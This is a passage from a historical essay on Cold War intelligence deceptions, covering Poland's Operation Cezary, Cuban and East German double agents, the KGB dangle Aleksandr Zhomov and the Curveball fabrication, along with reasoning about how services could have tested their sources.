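Poland's Ministry of Public Security built a false resistance command around one captured member of a real underground, much as Soviet officers had built their invented German force in Belarus around one captured colonel a few years earlier. The ministry called the operation Cezary (Caesar). From 1948 to 1952 the West sent the false command money, radios and agents, mainly through the CIA and Britain's SIS. Polish security schools were still teaching the operation as a model in the 1980s, according to *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”* (Frydrych-Dominiak, 2022).

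The real underground was Wolność i Niezawisłość ("Freedom and Independence"), or WiN. Five colonels from the Home Army, the wartime resistance, founded it in Warsaw on 2 September 1945, according to *Freedom and Independence (WiN)* (2020) by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN). They wanted to replace armed struggle with political work for honest elections, although some of their partisan units kept fighting. Between 20,000 and 30,000 people belonged to WiN at some point.

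The police broke up WiN's leadership four times. They arrested the first president in November 1945, and he soon began giving away WiN's premises, funds and contacts. The second leadership lasted about a year and the third a few weeks. The fourth ended with the arrest of Łukasz Ciepliński in November 1947. By then the communists had rigged the elections, and WiN's remaining leaders were counting on a new world war to free Poland.

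The arrests could not reach WiN's Foreign Delegation in London, which emissaries of the second leadership had set up in the late summer of 1946. The Delegation carried messages and money between Poland and the West. If the ministry could convince the Delegation that WiN still had a leadership, the Delegation would convince the Western services.

### Who played the Fifth Command

From the spring of 1948 the ministry supplied that leadership itself and called it the Fifth Command. The historian Frazik credits Stefan Sieńko with making this possible. Sieńko had worked in the information department of the fourth leadership and changed sides after his arrest. Dąbrowski, in *Zaplątani w operację „Cezary”*, attributes Sieńko's credibility abroad to his ties to Józef Maciołek, who went to the West in 1946 and built up WiN's outposts there. Sieńko had served under Maciołek during the war. The two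 men were also related, and Maciołek treated him like a son.

Sieńko could therefore tell the truth about who he was and where he had worked. The only change since Maciołek last saw him was that he had come under hostile control.

Henryk Wendrowski, a security officer who helped devise the plan, usually played the Fifth Command's head of intelligence. Its fictitious commander was called Kos ("Blackbird"). Frazik writes that an agent named Stanisław Rybicki played Kos several times, while Frydrych-Dominiak says that Wendrowski and two other officers used the name. Both may be right, as long as nobody who had met one Kos met another.

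The ministry used dozens of agents in the operation, but only a few of them knew what it was. Many others in the false WiN were sincere. Wilhelmina Targowska, a former Home Army courier, carried messages for the leadership from January 1951 and brought in old comrades. Frazik describes her as a fervent patriot who unknowingly made the deceivers credible. Garbo's subagents could all be imaginary because the Germans could not visit them, but the Fifth Command had to receive visitors, so it needed real members. The ministry invented only its leadership.

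Maciołek negotiated support from British intelligence, the US Defense Department and the CIA. The timing helped the deceivers, because the American programme of aid to underground movements began a few months after the Fifth Command appeared. Grabowski's *Ostiary i nie tylko*, a study of the Polish airmen who flew agents behind the Iron Curtain, dates the programme to 18 June 1948.

### An inspector who came home

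The Delegation sent its head of communications, Adam Boryczka, to look at the organisation. He made the trip, his fourth to Poland as an emissary, between 12 March and 23 April 1950. Wendrowski introduced him to a bodyguard, Czesław Krupowies, another security officer whose real task was to watch Boryczka.

On a trip to Kraków with Krupowies, Boryczka noticed that someone was following them. The followers were from the ministry and were doing the job badly. Krupowies arranged to separate from Boryczka for a moment, found an officer he recognized from the ministry building and ordered him to stop. Later the "leadership" moved Boryczka to a boarding house, saying Warsaw had become dangerous for him. On 23 April Krupowies rode with him on the Paris train as far as Katowice.

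Boryczka got home and could report in person, unlike the inspectors who reached Scherhorn's camp. This was a much better test, but it still failed to expose the false resistance. Boryczka was free, honest and experienced, yet he did not know he was part of a deception, as Siewierski confirms in a review of Piotr Lipiński's book *Kroków siedem do końca*. Even the men who followed him would have looked to him like proof that the police were hunting a real underground.

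An emissary's safe return is good evidence that a resistance network is genuine only if the enemy would have arrested him had it controlled the network. The ministry gained far more by letting Boryczka go than by arresting him, since he took its version of WiN back to people who trusted him. It arrested him in 1954, when the operation was over, and he stayed in prison until 1967.

The Delegation's letters to the Fifth Command also gave the ministry the names of people in Poland who might help. One letter led Krupowies to Irena Dolińska in Poznań, who was looking after old funds of the Polish socialist underground. Her brother, a socialist in exile, had agreed to lend WiN $10,000 from these funds. She was wary when Krupowies called on 9 January 1950, but he won her over a week later, and she handed him the money in Warsaw on 26 January. After the operation ended, a court sent her to prison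 for six years.

### From a rescue boat to a parachute

Stefan Skrzyszowski's case shows the whole cycle. A former Home Army soldier, he had deserted from the communist-run army and was living in Elbląg under a false name, working as a rescue-boat mechanic. In May 1951 he met Wendrowski and Sieńko, who told him they belonged to WiN. Sieńko offered to send him to the Delegation's centre in West Germany for training.

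Krupowies met Skrzyszowski several times in Łódź that autumn. Before leaving, Skrzyszowski gave him the names of people who might be useful to the organisation, so the ministry had gained information from him before he crossed the border. Krupowies was to take him to the frontier on 5 November with a second recruit, Bronisław Sigda. Sigda suspected a provocation and escaped from the train the day before, but Skrzyszowski continued and crossed the border.

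He trained as a radio operator at Langen in West Germany. On the night of 4 November 1952 an American aircraft dropped him over Pomerania with another operator, Dionizy Sosnowski, to join the Fifth Command. He gave Wendrowski the money and instructions he had brought for WiN, and the security police arrested him. He was sentenced to death and executed. The authorities also arrested Wanda Salmonowicz, the mother of his unborn son, and she later described how interrogators had kicked and beaten her while she was pregnant.

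The Fifth Command sent the West recruits like Skrzyszowski, as well as false reports by radio and through emissaries. The West's requests were mostly about preparing for war. Frydrych-Dominiak describes two documents that the CIA sent. "Plan Volcano" set out how WiN should destroy Poland's transport junctions and main factories if a third world war broke out, and "Plan X" covered what the underground should do just before and during the war. Siewierski, however, attributes Volcano to WiN's Foreign Delegation and says that Marian Strużyński, an agent the ministry had placed in the false organisation, obtained it. Either way, Warsaw learned from the plan which targets to guard.

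According to Frydrych-Dominiak, the ministry took in a total of 17 radios, more than a million dollars and several hundred kilograms of gold. Siewierski repeats the figure for gold. These totals presumably come from the ministry's own records, since nobody else could have counted what arrived, and the ministry had reason to exaggerate its success.

### Why Warsaw ended it

On 27 December 1952 the ministry closed the operation on Moscow's orders. Newspapers printed statements by "Kos" and "Wiktor", supposedly two WiN leaders who had decided to surrender. Frydrych-Dominiak attributes the timing to the size of the operation, which by then involved about 100 officers and risked getting out of control. Siewierski thinks the main reason was fear that the Americans would discover the truth.

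The two reasons are related, because every officer who joined was another person who could make a mistake or talk. Grabowski also mentions an unconfirmed report that a second group parachuted in around the same time as Skrzyszowski, with orders to find out whether the drops to the Fifth Command were a provocation. If the report is true, the ministry had good reason to end the operation while it could still choose when. Announcing the deception also allowed the ministry to use it as propaganda. Officials had already accused the Americans of dropping potato beetles on Polish fields, and could now accuse them of dropping saboteurs too.

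The police arrested about 230 people. The courts sentenced 15 of them to death and 55 to long prison terms. People who trusted the Fifth Command had in effect identified themselves to the police, sometimes years before the arrests.

The ministry had also used the false organisation against the last partisans in the forests. Łabuszewski's *Kryptonim „Obszar”* traces this to a meeting in August 1950, when officials admitted that their usual methods were failing in the north-east. County offices competed for small successes, and when the police killed two or three partisans, the bands soon replaced them. So in 1951 the ministry sent Janusz Terlikowski, a medical student whom the police had recruited in a prison cell, to a partisan leader known as Głuszec. Terlikowski offered to treat Głuszec's sick child, which helped overcome his distrust, and then introduced a "Major Sten" from headquarters.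 Sten told the partisans to stop open fighting, collect intelligence and pick men to train in the West.

The ministry had protected the plan by telling very few of its own people about it, but this secrecy later damaged the plan. In October 1951 another of the ministry's agents came to see Głuszec, claiming to represent a different national organisation. Łabuszewski thinks it unlikely that anyone had told this agent about Terlikowski. Głuszec could see that the underground was dying, so he found it odd that it could spare so many envoys, and he became suspicious. The police did not catch Głuszec until September 1953.

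### The Berg affair

The exposure of the false WiN also hurt exiles in other groups. Several Polish parties abroad had joined in a Political Council, which worked with the CIA and had a centre at Berg in Bavaria. When that cooperation became public after Cezary ended, the exile president, August Zaleski, and many former Home Army officers condemned it. The resulting quarrel, known as the Berg affair, split the Polish exile community.

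The exiles disagreed about whether Poles could take a foreign intelligence service's money and still speak for Poland. The dispute became much harsher after the failure in Warsaw, because some of the money and people had gone straight to the secret police. The ministry had also infiltrated the Council. Frazik found that Jan Ostaszewski, who worked at the Council's liaison post in Germany, was a ministry agent, as was the woman in Warsaw to whom he sent a package in November 1951.

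### The Trust and other warnings

Siewierski compares Cezary with the Trust, a Soviet operation of the 1920s. The Soviet security service controlled a monarchist underground inside the Soviet Union and passed it off as independent to Russian exiles and foreign intelligence services. It let some visitors tour the underground and go home impressed, as Boryczka did later, and in 1925 it used the Trust to lure the British agent Sidney Reilly to his death. A participant fled to Finland in 1927 and exposed the operation, so the method had been public knowledge for two decades when the Fifth Command appeared.

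WiN was a real organization. It had thousands of members, its leaders had stood trial, and its Delegation in London was older than the false command. The precedent would have led a Western officer to ask whether WiN was invented, but he needed to ask who had been running it since November 1947.

The weakest point in the arrangement was that he also had to rely on the Delegation for most of what he knew. The exiles spoke the language and knew the people, but without an organisation at home they had little to offer a foreign service. A CIA officer could mistake their confidence in the Fifth Command for a second opinion, although it rested on the same letters and the same few men in Warsaw. Grabowski notes that the American government hired Polish exiles to fly the aircraft so that it could deny any part in these operations. The need for deniability also made it harder to send an American to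 check.

Some people in the West had not learned from earlier deceptions. Reinhard Gehlen may still have believed that Scherhorn's camp was real. Grabowski names him as one of two men chosen to organise similar work in Bulgaria, Romania and the Soviet Union.

Western officers could have spotted one warning sign without any contact with Poland. The police had destroyed four real leaderships in about 26 months, or one every six or seven months. At that rate, a genuine fifth leadership would have had a 2% to 3% chance of surviving two years, while a false one was certain to survive. An officer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the Fifth Command was false should have raised his estimate to about 90% by the spring of 1950. Even if he halved the expected rate of arrests, reasoning that the new leaders might be fewer and more careful, he should still have put the chance at about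 60%. Instead, the command's survival probably made it look competent.

The clearest doubts on record came from Poles whom the false WiN approached directly. In January 1950 Krupowies went to see Franciszek Kamiński, a former commander of the peasant movement's wartime troops. Kamiński denied knowing the people Krupowies mentioned and told him to leave. Krupowies kept trying through a go-between, Marianna Czetwertyńska. In August she told him that Kamiński had reached London without WiN's help, and in the autumn she broke off contact.

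Some partisans had already met Wendrowski and Krupowies in 1946, when the two took part in another false command, in Silesia. It offered to move partisans of a different organisation to safety in western Poland, and the security police murdered many of those who accepted. One commander, Antoni Biegun, had reportedly received a warning about two police agents, and he saved most of his men by refusing to go. Another, Józef Zadzierski, recognised the offer as a provocation and sent a courier to alert others in Silesia, but the courier told nobody and then helped Krupowies recruit more people.

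## How did nearly all the CIA's agents in Cuba and East Germany come to be doubled?

Poland's security ministry had deceived the CIA with one false organisation. Cuba and East Germany deceived the agency with dozens of individual agents for more than twenty years. The CIA did not learn how badly Cuba had fooled it until the summer of 1987.

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car into Austria and gave himself up to American diplomats in Vienna. *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, by the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, reported that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent. Some had been loyal to Fidel Castro from the beginning, and Cuban intelligence had turned the rest. CIA sources told the columnists that the agency had passed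 the doubles' false reports to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007, later put the number of doubles at about four dozen. MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) says they operated over almost three decades. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says 40 years, which can't be right, because Castro had been in power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected.

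It is less clear how many of the four dozen had ever been genuine. MercoPress describes them all as Castro's recruits. But *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of Latell's book in the CIA's journal, describes them as CIA spies whom the Cubans discovered and turned, and mentions dangles as an additional group.

### Cuba shows its doubles on television

A month after the defection, Cuban television began a six-part series about the CIA. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* describes film of American diplomats wandering in the woods outside Havana, picking up bags and leaving electronic equipment, apparently unaware of the camera. The series also presented Cubans who said they had penetrated the CIA. The Washington Free Beacon's report on a journal article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, puts their number at 27.

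On 24 July ten of them met reporters in Havana. They displayed radios hidden in a briefcase, a picnic basket and two toolboxes. They also showed hollow artificial rocks in which they said the CIA had left them money. One said the CIA had given him a medal at the suggestion of its director, William Casey.

American officials replied that Cuba wanted to endanger legitimate diplomats, distract its people from problems at home and reduce the effect of a recent defection. The State Department protested that Cuba had done irreparable damage to the people it named as CIA officers, some of whom now worked at other embassies. In the Los Angeles Times account, no American official addressed whether the ten had been CIA agents.

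The Cuban government had an interest in boasting, and its witnesses were unreliable on some points. They accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever, but their only evidence was that their CIA contacts had asked about health conditions on the island. They also gave reporters several different reasons for going public. Time magazine suggested a simpler reason, that Aspillaga had already exposed them.

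Aspillaga had reasons to exaggerate too, since a defector's value depends on what he knows. The CIA's files contain a Miami Herald report from September 1987 in which a former American intelligence official doubted Aspillaga's rank and thought he sounded "more like a cop". But Aspillaga and the Cuban government had opposite interests, and both said that Cuba had run many doubles. The radios suggest that the CIA had equipped these people, although they don't establish when Cuban intelligence gained control of them. The stronger claim, that nearly every agent was a double, depends mostly on Aspillaga and the CIA officers who checked his names and dates.

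All ten at the press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. Coffey quotes a defector who explained how this could happen even when the CIA chose the person. If the Cubans learned that a CIA officer was interested in a Latin American in a third country, the defector said, "we'd beat them to the punch". Begoum called this method a stake-out.

The CIA met several of the ten far from Cuba, in Spain, Panama, India and Japan. Meeting abroad protects an agent from the local police and gives his handler time to question him, but it does much less to protect the CIA from an agent who was already working for the other side when he left home. Latell also admitted that the CIA had underestimated its opponent, never imagining that "little Cuba" could run a world-class intelligence service.

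### What the East Germans claimed

Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, claimed in his memoirs that by the late 1980s he knew that every CIA agent who had worked in East Germany had either changed sides or been on his side from the start. Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, two officers of the Stasi, the East German state security ministry, wrote in 2009 that they had never managed to place an agent inside the CIA, but had still detected every CIA operation on East German territory through double agents and other counterespionage. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Wolf had identified a CIA officer who was working from West Germany to recruit East Germans, and sent him double agents.

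These men were describing their own success after their country had disappeared, when little else of their work had lasted. Wolf also could not have known that there were no CIA agents he had missed, because he could count only the ones he had found.

Two senior Americans partly support him. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years. Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the CIA's failures, so it is hard to dismiss the Stasi's version as a boast. But neither said that every agent was a double, at least as the Washington Free Beacon reports their statements.

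Fischer accepts the strong version and argues that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA knew only what Wolf wanted it to know about East Germany. He points out that the CIA had no warning that the Berlin Wall would be built and learned from television that it was opening. The second example is weak, because the Wall opened after an East German official bungled an announcement at a press conference, which a genuine agent in Berlin could easily have missed too.

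### How the genuine agents disappear

Fischer blames part of the CIA's trouble in the Soviet Union on its failure to recruit agents directly, which left it dependent on volunteers. Relying on volunteers lets the opponent choose who comes forward. The Cuban cases show that recruiting directly did not solve this problem if the opponent could guess whom the CIA would approach.

Genuine agents also risked being caught by the local police, while doubles did not. Suppose, for illustration, that the CIA starts with ten genuine agents and ten dangles in a country, and that the police catch 30% of the remaining genuine agents each year. After five years, fewer than two genuine agents are left, while all ten dangles are still reporting, so about 86% of the agents are doubles. If the police also turn half of the people they catch, the share is about 89% after five years and 98% after ten. So even if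 half of the CIA's recruits were genuine at first, nearly all of its remaining agents could eventually be doubles.

The doubles could make the arrests more likely. A double knows when and where an American diplomat will leave a package for him, so the police can follow that diplomat and see which other agents he deals with. The Cubans eventually accused 151 people who had worked permanently or temporarily at the American mission in Havana of spying over ten years.

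Once most of the agents are doubles, they confirm one another's reports, and a genuine new agent who contradicts them looks like the fraud. A source inside the opposing service could have exposed the deception, but in Cuba the CIA seems to have had none that could warn it before Aspillaga arrived in Vienna.

### A KGB officer on the night train

Soviet intelligence went further and used a member of its own staff. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, pieced the case together from published accounts because the CIA's files are apparently still secret. The accounts conflict in places, and one dates the start of the case a year later than the others.

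In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the CIA's Soviet division, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were spying for the United States. The CIA lost these agents over the next year and a half and wanted to know why. To protect Ames, the KGB supplied explanations that did not involve a traitor in the CIA. One was that its internal counterintelligence arm, the Second Chief Directorate, was brilliant at following CIA officers around Moscow, and that the officers and their agents had been careless.

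Aleksandr Zhomov, the 32-year-old supervisor of the surveillance teams, delivered this explanation. In May 1987 he approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, in the last car of the Red Arrow, the overnight train to Leningrad. He gave Downing a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In the note, Zhomov described his job accurately but left out his name. He wrote that he was tired of the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he would spy for the CIA if it got him to America. The CIA named him GTPROLOGUE.

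The note also told Downing how they would communicate. Every Friday night Downing was to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave the car unlocked with his briefcase inside, and go in for a meal or a film. Zhomov would search the briefcase, as a KGB officer might, and leave documents in it. If Downing had questions, he could put them in a marked envelope. The two men could also brush past each other on the train.

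The CIA accepted the plan. Downing gave up his Friday nights, and Zhomov came about once a month, on a Friday of his own choosing. They never had a long conversation. If Downing had asked for a proper meeting, Zhomov could have answered that his own surveillance teams would notice his absence and that officers in his directorate had no professional reason to travel abroad. The CIA had almost no control over him, in Begoum's sense of the word, because it could only threaten to expose him or stop cooperating.

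### Real dangles as proof

In June 1987 Zhomov warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send it a series of false volunteers, to keep the Moscow station too busy for real ones. The volunteers began arriving in July and matched his descriptions. He also gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the agents it had lost and what had happened to each, and credited every loss to his directorate's skill.

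Zhomov's warning was true and the CIA could check it, but it was poor evidence that he was genuine. The KGB decided when to send the volunteers, so Zhomov could predict them equally well whether or not the KGB controlled him. By the rule for odds given earlier, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The list of lost agents was weak evidence too, because the KGB had already arrested them and naming them gave the CIA nothing it could still use.

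The CIA then ran the false volunteers as if it believed them, because turning them all away might have made the KGB suspect Zhomov. They soon took up most of the station's time and staff, just as Zhomov had said the KGB intended. The KGB handled two of them so clumsily that it exposed them as false. Orleans thinks this should have made the CIA more suspicious of Zhomov, since he had described a highly capable directorate. The station seems to have blamed the clumsiness on the usual poor Soviet tradecraft.

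### The rule about staff officers

Zhomov's rank was a strong argument in his favour inside the CIA. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, had reviewed the volunteers whom James Angleton's counterintelligence staff had condemned as provocations, and concluded that most were probably genuine. He also noted that the KGB had not dangled one of its own staff officers in any of these cases, since a staff officer would know too much if he really defected. Over time, people in the Soviet division turned this into a rule of thumb that the KGB "did not dangle staff officers". FBI agents had separately come to believe the same thing.

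The study could not support so firm a rule, and nothing suggests that Gerber thought it could. If most of the volunteers were genuine, the study contained few dangles to generalise from. If there were ten, and the KGB used a staff officer for one dangle in ten, there would still be a 35% chance that none of the ten was a staff officer.

The rule also became less useful once the KGB knew about it. Ames first told the KGB which of its dangles the CIA had already recognised, and later coached it on how to improve them. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about the staff officer rule as well. If so, the KGB had a reason to choose Zhomov for his rank, and that rank was no longer evidence that he was genuine.

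### Doubts, straw polls and a passport

Gerber, who now headed the CIA's Soviet division, and his deputy, Paul Redmond, were suspicious of Zhomov from the start. They decided to run him anyway, reasoning that he would be valuable if genuine, and that if he was a dangle, they could learn from his reports what the KGB wanted to hide. Gerber was still sceptical when he left the post in 1989. His successor, Milt Bearden, resisted the counterintelligence officers' objections but had doubts of his own.

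Those officers wanted to test Zhomov with questions. Some of the division's leaders held back because they feared that sharp questions would "make him mad". When the CIA did ask, the officers found his answers vague or improbable. He said he was saving his best material until he was safely out of the country. But he never asked when the CIA would get him out, which is odd because he had supposedly become a spy in order to leave. After his first deliveries, he provided nothing that was certain to hurt the KGB.

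In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the same directorate, defected in New Jersey. He recognised Zhomov from a photograph, which gave the CIA its agent's name. Papushin did not know that Zhomov was a double, but he said Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. This was the first independent information the CIA had about Zhomov, and it contradicted the motive Zhomov had given.

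By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the operation were taking a straw poll after each exchange with him. A majority thought he was genuine in only about half of the polls. They finally tested him by offering to take him out of the country, a test he could not pass with words. He agreed and sent photographs for an American passport, which the CIA left for him at a hiding place in Moscow. He was to travel to Estonia on 10 July and take the ferry to Helsinki.

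Zhomov had not appeared by 14 July. That night the new station chief, Mike Cline, took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad with his wife in case Zhomov tried to make contact, and a man slipped her a note. The writer complained angrily that the identity the CIA had given him was too risky to use, and said he would have to lie low. When the Clines reached Leningrad, they saw Zhomov working openly with the team that was following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

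The exfiltration was a better test than the questions because a controlled agent could not complete it without leaving KGB control. Similarly, the plan to fly the wounded out of Scherhorn's camp could have exposed that fraud to Berlin. But the exfiltration test came three years late, and it gave the KGB an escape route and a doctored passport to study.

The KGB may not have gained much from its main story. Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA considered surveillance a more likely cause of its losses than a traitor. CIA investigators began looking at Ames as one of several suspects in November 1989, and he remained free until 1994. Zhomov may have helped delay the investigation, but nobody has shown by how much.

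He did more definite harm to a genuine source. In 1989 his reports about dangles apparently led the CIA to dismiss Sergey Fedorenko, a Russian volunteer, as possibly under KGB control. Ames was one of the few people in the CIA who disagreed.

Zhomov also took the CIA's money. The Washington Free Beacon puts the amount at about $1 million, but Orleans considers that figure unproven.

### Ninety-five reports without a warning

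After Ames's arrest, a team of analysts and operations officers spent more than a year assessing the damage. It discovered that the CIA had been giving policymakers reports from Soviet-controlled agents without telling them about the Soviet control. The CIA director's official *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995), issued on 31 October, confirms that readers "were not informed" that some of the most sensitive reports came from agents whom the CIA knew or suspected were controlled by the KGB or its Russian successor.

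That statement gives no figures, but Deutch gave some in a second statement in December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995), he said that 35 reports had come from double agents without proper warning, and another 60 from agents whom the CIA suspected. Three of the 95 had gone to the president. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter had put the number sent to presidents at 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995).

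This failure differed from London's in the Netherlands because some people in the Soviet division knew or suspected that the agents were controlled but left this out of the reports. Readers therefore had no reason to be careful. The CIA's rules allowed it to circulate a double agent's information as long as the report clearly identified it as such. Sources told the newspaper that one reports officer, whose job included describing the agents to readers, was responsible for most of the known cases. Three former directors said they had not known.

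Officials disagreed about how much harm the reports had done. Specter first claimed that they had exaggerated Soviet military power and led the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars on weapons. Larry Combest, who chaired the House intelligence committee, answered that nobody had shown the information to be false, and he thought it was genuine feed material. Deutch said that the effect on weapons programmes had been negligible in some cases and measurable "only on the margin" in others. But Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) quotes him as telling Congress that the reports had played a substantial part in "shaping the debate" about Russian military strength.

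### Was it a massive failure?

Fischer calls the whole record a "massive but largely ignored intelligence failure". He counts nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union, and blames careerism and a bureaucratic culture. He is not a neutral observer, since he sued the CIA in 1996, claiming that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. But he also worked in its Soviet division during the Cold War, and the main facts about Cuba do not depend on his account.

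According to Fischer, the CIA defended itself by saying that the doubles had supplied some good intelligence even while the other side controlled them. This is probably true, since some feed material is accurate. But the other side chooses which facts to send, so even true reports can leave a false impression. The readers of those 95 reports could not allow for this because they did not know that the sources were controlled.

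The phrase "largely ignored" is harder to defend. Orleans notes that the CIA was already developing a formal system for checking its agents for hostile control in 1987, and introduced it in 1991. The congressional committees questioned the CIA publicly in 1995. Deutch reprimanded or warned several officers, and announced that counterintelligence staff and analysts would help check agents from the beginning of each case. But the 1991 system did not stop the unlabelled reports, which continued until 1994.

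## How did Curveball's invented weapons laboratories pass as intelligence?

Curveball, the Iraqi engineer who made up a story about mobile germ laboratories, had no hostile service behind him, unlike the doubles in Havana and Moscow, so the usual ways of catching a double would have missed him. A defector such as Aspillaga can name a double because other officers know about the case, and codebreakers can sometimes read what those officers write about him, but nobody in Baghdad was writing about Curveball. An offer of escape like the one that exposed Zhomov would not have tested Curveball either, because he had already reached Germany and wanted to stay there.

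A service can still catch a fabricator by checking ordinary facts, such as where he worked, when he was in the country and who remembers him. In Curveball's case, most of that evidence was in Iraq, and CIA officers didn't check it until after the invasion.

### The business of inventing reports

Inventing intelligence takes very little. A genuine network needs couriers, money and luck, and the police may arrest its members at any time. Ostro, who sold the Germans his reports from Lisbon, had no agents to pay or lose, and neither did Garbo before MI5 took him on. A fabricator can also answer any question a customer asks, because he can make up the answer.

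Suppose, to use invented figures, that a service pays $1,000 for a report and an honest source spends $900 of it on travel, bribes and subsources. He earns $100, while a fabricator keeps nearly all the money and can write another report tomorrow. If the service cuts its price to $800, the honest source would lose money on each report and has to stop, but the fabricator can carry on. The service could pay only for reports that prove correct, but it tends to use such sources for places where it can't check what they report.

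After the war, American intelligence had this problem with the eastern European exiles it relied on for news from behind the Iron Curtain. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills*, a 2024 article in *Cold War History*, describes one exile group that turned out to be a paper mill, the Association of Hungarian Veterans. This group and others like it lost most of their good sources, and communist security services penetrated them. By the mid-1950s the Americans had cut them off. An exile group that loses its sources still has staff to support and a customer who expects reports, so it could gradually start inventing them without having planned a fraud. Because of the penetration, a customer could also have been buying both inventions and enemy deception from the same office, a possibility that was never settled for the Klatt bureau in Sofia.

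### A new story at the refugee centre

Curveball flew into Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and applied for political asylum. According to *The Curveball Saga*, a Los Angeles Times investigation (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled Iraqi government money and faced prison at home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons.

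Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, assigned Curveball two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. He said that he had started working in 1995 for Rihab Taha, a microbiologist who had helped run Iraq's earlier germ weapons programme, and that in 1997 he had helped assemble a truck-mounted unit in a warehouse at the Djerf al Nadaf complex outside Baghdad. He named more than a dozen colleagues and six sites where Iraq might be hiding such vehicles, and he helped the Germans build a scale model of the warehouse.

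He was vague about the rest, which worked in his favour. He had visited only one of the six sites, and he couldn't say which microbes the trucks were meant to produce. A BND analyst told Drogin and Goetz that it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed expertise in biological weapons. But limiting his claims also gives a fabricator fewer chances to make a mistake.

The story fitted what Western experts already suspected. UN inspectors had speculated since 1992 that Iraq was making germs in vehicles, and in 1994 they stopped trucks in Baghdad marked as ice cream vans and found ice cream in them. In 1995 Iraq admitted to having produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. Curveball dated the mobile programme to 1995, when Iraq would have needed to replace the fixed sites it was losing. CIA analysts found this logical, but anyone who had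 followed the inspections could have worked it out. The CIA later decided that he had combined some facts with internet research and office gossip. Iraqi records show that officials at his old workplace had considered mounting seed-processing machinery on trucks in 1995, so he may have started from a real idea.

American contractors confirmed that the design Curveball described would work, which was good evidence that he was an engineer but much weaker evidence that Iraq had built it. A former US defence official who had helped question about 50 Iraqi refugees in Germany said most of what they offered was "garbage". If, for example, one in twenty refugees' weapons stories were true, and all of the true stories and three in ten of the invented ones described a workable design, then hearing a workable design would raise the chance that a story was true from 5% to only about 15%.

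### From Arabic to German to English

The Germans usually questioned Curveball in Arabic through an interpreter, though he sometimes used English and later some German. The BND summarised the interviews in German and sent the summaries to a team in Munich from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The team translated them into English and wrote its own summaries, and the DIA's office near Washington sent 95 reports to the CIA. Artists there turned Curveball's rough sketches into detailed drawings, which the analysts studied.

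Each person who summarised a report had to leave something out, and a caveat is easier to drop than a claim. If each of four summaries keeps a caveat 80% of the time, the caveat has a 41% chance of surviving all four. Robin Butler, who led the British inquiry into pre-war intelligence, told Drogin and Goetz, for example, that Curveball had described trucks producing a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads, but that the BND's incomplete reports led the British to assume the trucks could make weapons-grade agents.

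The German and American accounts also differ over whether Curveball claimed to have witnessed an accident. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN in February 2003 that an eyewitness had been at the site when 12 technicians died from exposure to biological agents. BND officials say Curveball had only heard rumours of it. But in May 2000 they let a CIA doctor test his blood for signs of exposure, which would have had little point if he had only claimed to have heard about the accident. He may have told the story in more than one way, or the Germans may have remembered it more cautiously after the war.

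None of the Americans who passed on the reports tried to find out who Curveball was. The Germans would not let them meet him, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. The DIA's branch for human sources, the Defense HUMINT Service, took this to mean that it had no duty to vet him. *Case Study* (WMD Commission, 2005), the Iraq chapter of an inquiry ordered by President Bush, called the service's failure "even to attempt to validate" Curveball's reporting a major failure of tradecraft. The service's officials told the Commission that they were just a "conduit" and that a source was validated if the analysts believed his information.

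Analysts can judge from a report whether a story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the source's claimed position, but not whether he ever held that position. As the Commission pointed out, that part of validation falls to the officers who collect intelligence, and they can often learn something useful even about a source they aren't allowed to meet.

### Warnings about the man and his story

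The doctor who took Curveball's blood noticed that he spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. Early in 2001 the Germans complained that he was "out of control" and that they couldn't find him. He needed them less by then, and he largely stopped cooperating once he had asylum. In April 2002 the British service MI6 told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting because of the technical detail, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

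The Commission conceded that the early warnings pointed more to instability than to lying. That is fair, since a genuine defector who fears for his family may also drink, sulk and miss appointments. Curveball's English should have made the Americans ask why the BND was giving them false reasons for denying them access to him, but it was weak evidence on whether the trucks existed.

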